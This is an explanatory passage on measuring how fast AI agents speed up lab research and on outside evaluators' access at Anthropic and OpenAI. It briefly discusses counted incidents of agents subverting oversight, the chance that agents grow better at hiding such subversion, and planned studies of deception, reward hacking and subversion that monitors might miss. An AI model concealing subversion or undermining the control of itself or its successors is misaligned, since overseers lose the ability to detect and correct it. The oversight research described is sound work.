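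The distribution of compute helps to distinguish between these explanations. If agents used 5% of the compute in the first year and 25% in the second, spending on them rose from $150 million to $1.7 billion, or from about 13% to 59% of the lab's total spending on labour, human and AI. If they still used 5% in the second year, their share of labour spending would be about 22%, and most of the new money would have gone to experiments or training. Even these figures could understate the growth in agents' work, because agents that become cheaper can do far more for the same money.

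Counts of subversion need similar care. If a lab records 10 incidents in a million agent sessions one year and 30 in six million the next, the count has tripled but the rate per session has halved. The recorded rate may also have fallen because the agents became better at hiding subversion.

Labs need many of these figures to run their own research. OpenAI and Anthropic have started to publish some, but they still choose what to publish and how to describe it. For example, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled its pace when its private estimate was a speedup of just under two times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that the public has learned about AI's risks mainly from the companies themselves. Even without better data than a lab has, outsiders add something by checking data that the lab has an interest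 in presenting well.

### What METR could see and publish at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the fullest example so far. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR says Anthropic offered it benchmark scores, compute data, metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, analyses of how much AI speeds up work, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

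Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say where redactions affected a finding. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they concealed.

METR had weaker formal rights when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks. That review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report, whereas the later assessment drew on details of compute and training that could help a competitor. The sensitivity of the evidence seems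 to have affected what the public saw more than METR's formal rights did.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a more lasting arrangement. Six METR staff would get employee-like access, in a role Anthropic compares to that of examiners who work inside banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, whose evaluators get less access and more limited publishing rights. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR did most of the work on its November assessment before this announcement, so the heavy redactions in that assessment don't show how narrow future redactions will be.

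### Evaluators inside OpenAI

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first resident assessors. Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the raw reasoning the models write before answering.

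OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It covers the cost of compute but doesn't pay Transluce. Transluce controls its report, although OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

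Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. This seriously limits what outsiders can learn about research automation, because a lab's strongest research agents may run on models that it hasn't released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), an earlier argument for resident evaluators, noted that some of the most severe risks may arise inside a company long before a release. It said that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

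Apollo's pilot at OpenAI comes closer to one of the metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research plans to study subversion, in which a model undermines the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Apollo will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may also explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on the work. But the announced plans for Apollo and Transluce concern how models behave rather than how fast OpenAI's research is moving, so they won't provide the missing outside estimate of that speed.

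### What outsiders can measure on their own

Outsiders can measure some things without access to a lab. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped them up. Outsiders can also estimate a lab's staff numbers and compute. But public discoveries can't show what an unreleased model contributes, and a lab's total compute doesn't show how much of it agents use.

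Money is probably a smaller obstacle than access. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August, partly to track recursive self-improvement. Security may be harder to improve quickly, even with money. Attackers stole one of METR's keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A lab will consider such attacks when deciding whether to share training data with an evaluator.

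Measurement can speed up capabilities in two ways. A test of research skill can become a training target, as RE-Bench did for Coordinal's agents. Competitors could also learn from a detailed account of why one lab is moving faster, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. They would learn much less from a single figure for the pace of progress than from the evidence behind it.

If evaluators can publish only their verdicts and not the evidence behind them, other researchers can't find errors in the methods or improve them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing the labs, because nobody has settled how to measure whether AI might escape human control. Companies also don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject.

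Confidential reporting is a partial compromise. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive metrics and possibly publish only industry-wide totals or averages. Because there are so few frontier labs, these figures would not hide much from the labs. If three labs reported an average capital share of 80%, a lab whose own share was 70% could work out that the other two averaged 85%. It still wouldn't know which methods they had used, and the public would have a figure that no company had chosen to release.
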